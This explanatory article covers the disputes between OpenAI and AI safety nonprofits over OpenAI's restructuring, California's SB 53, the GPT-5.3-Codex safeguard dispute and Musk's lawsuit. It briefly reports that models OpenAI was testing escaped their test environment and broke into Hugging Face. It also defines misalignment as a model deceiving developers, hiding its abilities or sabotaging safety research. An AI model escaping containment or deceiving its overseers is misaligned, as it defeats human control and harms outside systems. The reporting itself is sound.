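# Legal and reputational hostilities between AI companies and safety nonprofits

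## The companies, the nonprofits and what they once shared

Since 2024, companies that build advanced artificial intelligence and nonprofits that warn about its dangers have fought in American courts, in state legislatures and in the press. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is at the centre of most of these fights. Nonprofits campaigned against its conversion into a more conventional company and for a California law that binds it. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven of them. Investors and, by September 2026, senior officials in the Trump administration have also attacked the movement from which many of the nonprofits draw money and staff.

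Some observers see these hostilities as a dispute within one community. People at the AI companies and the safety nonprofits came up through the same online forums, took money from the same few donors and often worked for one another, so these observers think the quarrels are about tone, tactics and personal trust. Others think the two sides have incompatible goals. If a company has to keep releasing stronger models to repay its investors, and a campaign wants the law to be able to stop such releases, they cannot both get what they want, however polite they are to each other.

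### The companies and the accelerationists

OpenAI, which Sam Altman runs, competes directly with Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Both men have said that AI could end humanity. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Amodei told an interviewer he saw no reason in principle why an advanced system could not destroy humanity. The philosopher Émile Torres collects these and similar remarks in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who think advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

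Accelerationists want AI development to go as fast as possible and oppose most rules that would slow it. Their support comes mainly from investors and Washington. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, one of the loudest backers of this view, owns shares in OpenAI, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI czar and still an adviser, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose regulations would handicap the United States (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his under secretary Emil Michael have made similar arguments. The AI companies share investors with the accelerationists but do not always agree with them. When Trump rejected an international slowdown in September 2026, he did so despite loud warnings from Altman and Amodei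 (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

### The nonprofits

In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025), Hayden Field of The Verge listed seven groups that had disclosed subpoenas from OpenAI. Four of them are safety nonprofits, organisations that campaign, litigate or do research to reduce harm from advanced AI.

Encode is a youth-led advocacy group. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes it as one of the main groups behind California's laws on frontier AI. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, put its staff at three in a post reprinted in *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi. The Midas Project's only employee is its founder, Tyler Johnston, according to Briefly's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, a digest of Field's article. Johnston monitors the conduct of the leading AI companies.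 The project produced The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a large commercial company, and an open letter that drew more than 10,000 signatures.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the oldest of these nonprofits. Its founders in 2014 included the MIT professor Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Elon Musk gave it $10 million the following year. It is best known for a 2023 open letter that asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) does legal work, much of it on OpenAI's charitable obligations. Three of its staff and two people from Encode wrote the September 2026 report of Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that checks whether OpenAI keeps its promises to state attorneys general.

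The San Francisco Foundation and Ekō are general civic groups. The San Francisco Foundation is a community foundation that pools donors' money and makes grants in the Bay Area. It belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, including civil rights, labour and philanthropic groups, that worries that assets meant for the public will end up serving a company. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, compares OpenAI with the nonprofit health insurers that turned commercial in California in the 1990s. The state made them leave their charitable assets to independently governed foundations. Her argument does not depend on any view about extinction risk. Ekō, formerly SumOfUs, campaigns online against many kinds of corporate misconduct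 and relies largely on small donations from its members.

The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) is harder to classify. It got involved in AI over whether OpenAI could stop being a charity, so it is closer to the civic groups than to the safety groups.

### Shared money and shared staff

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Musk, Altman, the investor Peter Thiel and others pledged $1 billion. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* treats 2015 as a turning point for the whole field, because Musk was backing both OpenAI and FLI and the new sums far exceeded everything donors had given before.

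Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, also linked the companies and the nonprofits. It is a large source of money and staff for AI safety. Its best-known grantmaker in this field is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and gets most of its funds from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $30 million for OpenAI, spread evenly over three years. OpenAI had sought money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support and a seat on OpenAI's board for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who would oversee safety and governance work jointly with one other director.

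Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It therefore valued a close partnership more than the research the money would fund. It considered OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" and knew of no clear remaining disagreements, but said it would not be surprised by future ones. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She is now Anthropic's president.

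People in AI safety still argue over that grant. Critics say it helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up a dangerous race. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money anyway, from someone else or a little later, and that the grant at least got safety concerns heard. Both positions rest on a guess about what would have happened without the grant, which is why Campos and Schiff use it to show how hard such disputes are to settle.

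Amodei and Christiano each led OpenAI's safety team for a time. Both left after 2020, Christiano to start a research nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and Amodei to start Anthropic. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million, and put in $25 million himself. Moskovitz was another early backer. Tallinn's money was an investment, although Torres writes in Salon that he "donated" it. Two years later Tallinn was among the first to sign FLI's letter, which asked companies including Anthropic to pause their largest training runs.

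Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru attack both safety advocates and accelerationists under the acronym TESCREAL. Torres concludes that the doomers have done more to speed up AI than the accelerationists have. The investments establish a common origin, but they are weaker evidence about present aims. A shareholder may want a company to win or may want a say in how it behaves, and the size of the investment does not show which. How far Anthropic belongs to EA is also unsettled. Torres counts Dario Amodei as a member of the movement, while Scribner points out that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, even though Time magazine found deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders.

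Staff continue to move between organisations. Forlini reports that many effective altruists took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to make the technology safe from the inside. Policy people now also move to companies, funders and government. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists where several contributors now work: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic, Dean Ball at OpenAI, and Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins at Coefficient Giving. Michael Chen went to the California Office of Emergency Services, the agency to which AI companies must report serious incidents. Even the civic groups have some financial ties to OpenAI. PICO California, a network of faith and community organisers within the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, received $450,000 from an OpenAI grant fund and said it would stay in the coalition.

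### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required a shutdown capability, safety testing and annual outside audits. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener tied the new bill to the advice of a working group that Newsom had convened.

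California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and its heaviest duties fall on developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and must follow it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the role outside evaluators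 played. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and may not retaliate against safety staff who take evidence of catastrophic danger to the authorities. Only the attorney general can sue large developers for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

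The law sets no standard that a model must meet before release. According to Ziosi, the idea is to trust companies to design their own precautions, make them disclose the evidence, and give officials the means to check it, so that later laws rest on better information. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

Anthropic endorsed the final bill. OpenAI's position is disputed. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that OpenAI did not oppose the bill but favored a federal law that would override state laws. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had only submitted comments on "harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. But *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a law that OpenAI once fought.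 By August 2026, OpenAI was asking for a tougher version. In July, models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No disclosure rule applied, probably because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds involve death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

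### What the restructuring changed

From 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times their stake for the earliest investors. One of those investors who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit had the claim on anything beyond that. The restructuring of 28 October 2025 removed the cap. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, a company that must advance a stated mission as well as its shareholders' interests, and all its owners now hold ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the stakes as 26% for the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees, former employees and other investors. The Foundation's stake was then worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion, and Not For Private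 Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. The Foundation also receives extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The restructuring gave the Foundation a large asset that it can spend from sooner, but the Foundation lost its claim on everything above the cap if OpenAI becomes extremely rich.

The nonprofit's formal control changed less. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but backed down after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the terms on which Delaware agreed not to object. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. A committee of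 the Foundation's board can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

The weak point is that all the other Foundation directors initially sat on both boards. Bret Taylor, who chairs both, presents the closeness as an advantage. He argues in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the company's success will pay for the charity's work, which starts with a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience. Bell replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the two are tied together "at the ankles". Despite its name, the Foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that private foundations must pay out 5% of their assets a year.

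### The legal vocabulary

Much of the conflict has involved Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. A third-party subpoena makes the same kind of demand of someone outside the case, and OpenAI sent them to the seven nonprofits. Outsiders can also file an amicus brief, or "friend of the court" brief, to inform the judge's decision. Encode filed one in Musk's case before OpenAI subpoenaed it.

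## Nonprofit campaigns against OpenAI's restructuring and conduct

Nonprofits had been campaigning against OpenAI for months when its subpoenas reached Tyler Johnston and Max Tegmark in August 2025. They had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's restructuring, published a dossier on Altman and the board, and begun collecting signatures for an open letter. Encode had also supported some of Musk's arguments in court.

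The attorneys general mattered because a charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which under OpenAI's mission are all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review in October 2024. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. So the nonprofits were writing to officials who already had doubts about the plan. Under the plan OpenAI described in December 2024, a public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would fund work in areas such as health care, education and science.

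### Two appeals in April 2025

The first appeal came on 9 April from the Californian nonprofits, foundations and labour groups that later called themselves EyesOnOpenAI. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025) asked Bonta to investigate and sue. The groups wanted him to halt the restructuring while the state dealt with what they called the abuse of OpenAI's charitable assets, and to determine the value of those assets. They then wanted them transferred to one or more separate nonprofits with independent boards, which would have ended the OpenAI board's control of the assets.

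The second group wanted to keep the nonprofit in charge of the company, nearly the opposite of the first group's aim. Its open letter of 17 April, Not For Private Gain (2025), went to both attorneys general. The leading signatories were Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, Sunny Gandhi and Nathan Calvin of Encode, and Tyler Whitmer of LASST. Nine other former OpenAI employees signed, as did the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

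The signatories' case began with OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which give its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose. Delaware's courts hold that the directors of a charity with a limited purpose owe a special duty to that purpose, so the test of any restructuring is whether it serves the mission. The signatories argued that a fair price for the nonprofit's control would not meet that test, because no sum could buy back comparable influence over a leading AI company. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. They also pointed out that the attorneys general would lose their power over the business. Only shareholders could then sue its directors for neglecting the mission, and shareholders have a financial reason not to.

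The signatories put 13 questions to OpenAI through the attorneys general, including what had changed since May 2023, when Altman told Congress that the existing structure kept the company focused on its mission. They also asked for six safeguards to stay in place and for the removal of any director found to have compromised the board's decision.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that any change would serve to spread the benefits of AI more broadly, and that its new company would resemble those of other AI developers such as Anthropic. Its more serious argument was that rivals could offer investors and staff ordinary shares and it could not. The signatories replied that OpenAI had deliberately accepted this disadvantage in 2019, and that winning the race helps humanity only if OpenAI is a better steward of AGI than its competitors. They listed reasons to doubt that it is, including rushed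 safety tests and a broken promise to give a safety team 20% of its computing power.

That list is weaker evidence than the legal argument, because much of it rests on press reports and it does not compare OpenAI's record with those of other companies. The signatories conceded in a note that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly. The articles of incorporation do not settle the hard question between the two sides, which is whether the mission does better under a nonprofit with firm control of a company that may fall behind or one with looser control of a company that stays ahead.

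### OpenAI's reversal and its reply

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control after all. The campaigning nonprofits were not solely responsible for the decision. OpenAI attributed it to talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general, and Jennings's office attributed it to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The Financial Times had also reported in February that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for its nonprofit, possibly to fend off a hostile bid from Musk.

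A week later the campaign sent the attorneys general a follow-up letter, also titled Not For Private Gain (2025), which called the new proposal a possible step in the right direction and asked for details. OpenAI had published few, so the campaigners analysed what Delaware law would provide by default. They found that five of the six safeguards were still at risk and that the sixth, the cap on profits, would be removed. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article in the AI industry newsletter Obsolete, reports that SoftBank's finance chief said "nothing has really changed" from the company's point of view, which suggests that investors did not think they had lost much. SoftBank could withdraw $10 billion of its $30 billion investment if the restructuring failed.

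OpenAI's lawyers answered the Californian petition on 15 May in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They told Bonta that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because of the company's structure, and that others had made their investment conditional on changing it. They argued that if OpenAI could not compete for capital, companies with no charitable mission would develop AGI instead. Obsolete sees a contradiction with an earlier report that one of these rounds was oversubscribed, but a round can be oversubscribed even if many investors decline.

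The lawyers also wrote that the petitioners' legal positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall". Obsolete counted nearly 20 uses of Musk's name in the letter. At about the same time, OpenAI was emailing members of the coalition to offer a partnership built on trust. Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, forwarded the letter and the email to Obsolete and complained that OpenAI was now implying the coalition worked with Musk. The Not For Private Gain campaigners, a separate group, said that none of their signatories worked for a competitor and that they had received no money from Musk or any other competitor. Musk's lawsuit made some of the same legal arguments, but anyone objecting to a charity's conversion would probably make them, so the overlap is poor evidence of coordination.

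OpenAI disputed the petitioners' claim that it planned to remove all nonprofit control over its core work. Obsolete is right that this was the public plan when they wrote, and OpenAI changed it only afterwards. The dispute over Microsoft is less one-sided. The petitioners suggested that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, while the company's lawyers replied that Microsoft had no board seat and had given up its non-voting observer role in July 2024. Altman's threat to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft probably did help him return after the board fired him in November 2023, but that shows a great deal of influence rather than legal control.

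OpenAI also objected to the petition's description of the employees who had demanded Altman's return, which its lawyers read as accusing them of a cash grab. An anonymous former employee who had signed the demand told Obsolete that staff were in the middle of a share sale with millions of dollars at stake, and that many signed because they thought the company would otherwise die. Money seems to have been part of the motive, though one person's account is not enough to establish why hundreds of colleagues signed.

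### The OpenAI Files and the August letter

In June the campaign shifted its focus from the restructuring to the people in charge of it. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, another watchdog group, published *The OpenAI Files* (2025) on 18 June. They grouped their concerns under the restructuring, Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. Fortune (2025) reported that the document called for reforms to make OpenAI's leadership ethical and accountable to the public.

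The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), a press release, was harsher than the Files themselves. It accused Altman of repeatedly lying to board members and warned that the restructuring would put millions of Americans at risk. Readers can test the accusation against the evidence that the two groups collected, but the warning is a prediction that evidence of OpenAI's past conduct cannot establish. The Files' claim that OpenAI was about to remove the cap on investors' returns is correct. Some of the other material is harder to check because it came from confidential conversations with former employees and other people close to the company. The Files are also a collection of concerns and do not present OpenAI's side.

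OpenAI's best-known public response was about the Midas Project itself, not the accuracy of its report, the Files. Jason Kwon wrote in October that several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition, and that this raised questions about their funding. The exchange appears in thezvi's post. Johnston had already said that neither he nor his organisation had taken any part in Musk's case. He also told The Verge that the project's tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year.

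The two April groups and the Midas Project joined forces on 4 August for an open letter to OpenAI, published at openai-transparency.org. Encode (2025) announced it with more than 100 signatories, among them Hinton, the actor Stephen Fry and nine former members of OpenAI's staff, and the total later passed 10,000. This letter asked for information. Its seven questions covered:

- whether OpenAI would keep its legal duty to put the mission first
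- whether the nonprofit would lose power over the business
- what directors of the nonprofit stood to gain financially
- what would happen to the caps on investors' profits
- whether OpenAI would commercialise AGI
- whether it would stand by its Charter, the 2018 statement of its principles
- what the operating agreement between the nonprofit and the company contained

These were reasonable questions to ask a charity that exists to benefit the public, and only OpenAI could answer most of them. Calvin also said that OpenAI was "playing a shell game with the keys to humanity's future", which went further than the questions. Later in August Johnston received his subpoena, and OpenAI's demands to Encode included any documents on Musk's involvement with the letter. The terms of the restructuring eventually answered several of the questions, but in November 2025 OpenAI had still not published the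 details of the caps it was abolishing.

Ekō ran its own petition. Hayden Field's article in The Verge, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, mentions Ekō only as a subpoena recipient and does not describe the petition's demands or any reply from OpenAI.

### What the attorneys general required

Jennings and Bonta let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 on 20 conditions. Apart from the mission-first rule on safety and the committee that can halt releases, the conditions mostly concern oversight. The company must have a majority of independent directors and report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. Its senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general's staff every quarter. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights, and pay for the experts the attorneys general hire to examine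 it. The nonprofit had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors did not also sit on the company's board.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) appeared the month after the April letter and had the same lead authors. It calls the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan. Its component-by-component comparison lets readers check the April demands against the outcome.

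| What the April letter asked for | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit and competition | Met for safety and security decisions only |
| The attorneys general can enforce that duty | Partly met: they can act against the nonprofit's directors and over breaches of the 20 conditions |
| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and to help it | Partly met: the company adopted the Charter, but its certificate of incorporation does not contain the promise |
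| Investors' profits stay capped | Not met |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Not met |

The nonprofit's remaining control also has limits. It can dismiss the company's directors, but the other shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The campaigners were more worried about the overlap between the two boards. They wrote that the nonprofit's power to hire and fire means almost nothing if the directors who serve on both boards are loyal mainly to the company.

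In January 2025, press reports put the nonprofit's future stake in OpenAI at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company. It ended up with 26%, just below Microsoft's roughly 27%. Outsiders cannot calculate whether this makes up for the lost claim on profits above the caps, because OpenAI has disclosed neither the exact caps nor the number of extra shares the nonprofit may receive. Campaigners also disliked the extra shares because they depend on a tenfold rise in the share price, which means the body that is supposed to halt dangerous releases gains if the company grows quickly.

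EyesOnOpenAI got less than it wanted. The attorneys general secured a valuation and a larger stake for the foundation, but they left the assets with a board almost identical to the company's. Aguilar asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the foundation was real or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition asked Bonta in 2026 to investigate a contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras, which it considers further proof that the company has abandoned its mission. In a July 2026 commentary in Fortune, the coalition described its letter asking the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stock markets, to make OpenAI disclose the risks of its unusual governance before the company sells shares to the public.

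Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reports that Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, dismissed the terms as a "hastily arranged deal" that could not clean up unlawful conduct, and promised to fight on. The Not For Private Gain group instead thanked both attorneys general and published five signs by which to judge OpenAI's good faith, such as full-time staff for the safety committee and a nonprofit chief executive who is independent of the company. The difference suggests that the group was not acting for Musk.

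### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

After SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the watchdogs could cite a law as well as a charter. In February, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how much harm they could enable.

OpenAI said in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, that this was the first model it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The disputed clause of the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of models with High cybersecurity capability. Misalignment here means a model works against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them, hiding its abilities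 or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place.

OpenAI denied any violation, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said it had clarified this in the system card. It had no definitive test for such autonomy, so it relied on proxy evaluations, which measure related abilities, and on the judgment of internal experts. Both indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

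Calvin, writing for Encode, said he had read the documents and found them unambiguous. He argued that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor changed it before the release, and was now blaming the wording. The Midas Project also disputed the evidence on autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. Johnston called the lapse especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

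The critics are more persuasive than OpenAI on timing. OpenAI wrote the framework and could have amended it at any point, but it published its narrower reading alongside the model that the reading exempted. If a company can decide what an unclear clause means when it releases a model, it is not very tightly bound by its own framework. Both sides have weaker evidence on autonomy. Proxy tests can miss an ability, but a high benchmark score for an earlier model does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the kind of autonomy OpenAI meant.

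Fortune revised Nolan's article the day it appeared. It moved OpenAI's denial higher, changed the headline to make clear that the company disputed the charge, and explained what the statement in the system card was for. The changes made the coverage fairer to OpenAI, but Fortune did not withdraw the allegation.

Bonta's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action is known to have followed, but the table of contents in OpenAI's system card for its next model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, lists a section on misalignment risks and internal deployment. In July, after models OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, experts told Fortune (2026) that they again doubted whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguard. The break-in does not prove that OpenAI broke the law in February, but it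 makes the Midas Project's complaint look much less like a technicality.

### OpenAI's complaints about its critics

OpenAI has also gone to regulators, and its main target among the nonprofits was CANI. The coalition had backed AB 501, a California bill whose original version threatened the restructuring. In a letter described in Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025), OpenAI's lawyer wrote that CANI's arguments resembled those Musk was making in court, and asked about possible links between CANI and Musk. CANI denied any links.

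OpenAI then tried to subpoena the group, and later filed a complaint with the California Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying and campaign finance rules. According to NewsTalk 98.7's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*, OpenAI alleged multiple violations of the Political Reform Act and hidden ties to Musk. These charges are separate, since a group can break disclosure rules without secret backing from a billionaire. A company has every right to report a lobbyist that fails to register or name its funders.

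The Musk charge rested partly on a mistake. CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, which OpenAI took as a possible connection to Musk's carmaker. According to The Decoder, the owners, an elderly couple, told the San Francisco Standard that they had named the company after their street, formerly Tesla Street.

In April 2026, with the trial in Musk's lawsuit a few weeks away, OpenAI's Kwon asked Bonta and Jennings to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" in Musk's efforts to stop the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). The nonprofits had petitioned the same two officials a year earlier.

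## Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and how nonprofits were drawn in

The nonprofits could only ask the attorneys general to act, but Musk claimed he could sue OpenAI himself because he had helped found it and had given it money. His case ran for more than two years. It allowed outsiders to present their objections to the restructuring to a judge, and it allowed OpenAI to subpoena documents from people who were not parties to the case.

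### From state court to federal court

Musk first sued in California state court on 29 February 2024. His main claim was that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, a 2015 email exchange with Altman and a blog post together formed a contract, which he called the Founding Agreement. According to OpenAI's (2025) later counterclaims, he said this contract required the company to open-source its latest technology and not to license it to Microsoft. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. Musk withdrew it on 11 June, the day before the hearing, and gave no reason.

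He sued again in August, this time in federal court in Oakland. By November he had added his own AI company, xAI, as a plaintiff and Microsoft as a defendant. He eventually brought 26 claims, including fraud, antitrust violations and racketeering.

The most important claim was breach of charitable trust. Such a trust can arise when a donor gives money for a specific charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, or up to $45 million by his lawyers' count. He said he gave it on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit, but he had no written contract. At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked that this was a lot of money to hand over "on a handshake" (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Federal judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*).

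OpenAI had documents that cast doubt on both conditions. In 2015 Musk wrote that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better than a nonprofit alone. In 2017 he had his wealth manager register a for-profit company for the project, and he demanded a majority stake and initial control. He later proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla. On open source, the founding certificate promised to share technology only "where applicable". In January 2016 Musk agreed with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, that it would make sense to be less open as the work advanced.

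One email in the same filing helps Musk. When his co-founders refused him control, he told them either to leave and start something of their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. He could have wanted a company for himself and still donated to OpenAI on the understanding that it would remain a charity.

### Encode and the other outsiders

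On 29 November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the restructuring until trial. Judges grant these sparingly. They consider whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether the plaintiff would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and what serves the public interest.

Encode filed its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) on 27 December, the day after OpenAI published its plan for a public benefit corporation. The filing concerned the public interest and supported only the part of Musk's motion that would have blocked the restructuring. It did not address whether Altman had deceived Musk or whether OpenAI had kept investors away from xAI.

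Encode's legal argument was about whom the directors would serve. The directors of OpenAI's charity had to put its mission first, whereas Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the public benefit against the stockholders' financial interests. Under that law, members of the public also cannot claim that the directors owe them a duty. Encode also asked how a company that must seek a return for investors could keep the Charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival instead of competing with it.

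Encode also cited text messages from October 2022, which OpenAI had published on its website to show that Musk had once wanted a for-profit company. In them, Altman defended the capped-profit structure partly because it let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety". Encode argued that the nonprofit would lose this power if it gave up control. This argument is stronger than a general appeal to safety because Altman had given that power as a reason for the structure.

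The brief's lead signatory was Tyler Whitmer, then at a commercial law firm. Four months later, he was one of the main signatories of the Not For Private Gain letter, which he signed on behalf of LASST. The letter reused the brief's argument that no price could make up for losing control of AGI. Encode's press release (2024) also quoted support from Geoffrey Hinton and from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long worked on AI safety.

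Musk's side consented to Encode filing the brief, while OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Encode stated that no party's lawyer had written any of the brief and that nobody except Encode or its lawyers had paid for it. Courts expect this kind of statement, and it is good evidence that Musk did not pay for the brief. It does not cover Encode's funding in general, which OpenAI asked about the following year.

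The judge accepted Encode's brief and another from Jennings, the Delaware attorney general. Jennings could go to court herself, so she did not depend on Musk's case as Encode did.

In a statement of interest on 10 January 2025, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained how they thought the court should apply antitrust law. Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns* (2025) describes two points that helped Musk. The agencies said that OpenAI could not defeat a complaint about people serving on competitors' boards just by showing that they had since left. They also said that an agreement among investors not to fund a rival could be an illegal boycott even if a customer had organised it. The agencies took no position on whether Musk's factual allegations were true, and they did not discuss OpenAI's charitable mission. The headline of *Concurring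 Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which fellow FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, nevertheless calls the filing a statement "supporting Elon Musk".

### The injunction fails

Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction on 4 March 2025. She found the early emails between Musk and Altman "highly suggestive", but there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. It was therefore a "toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025), so he had not shown that he was likely to win.

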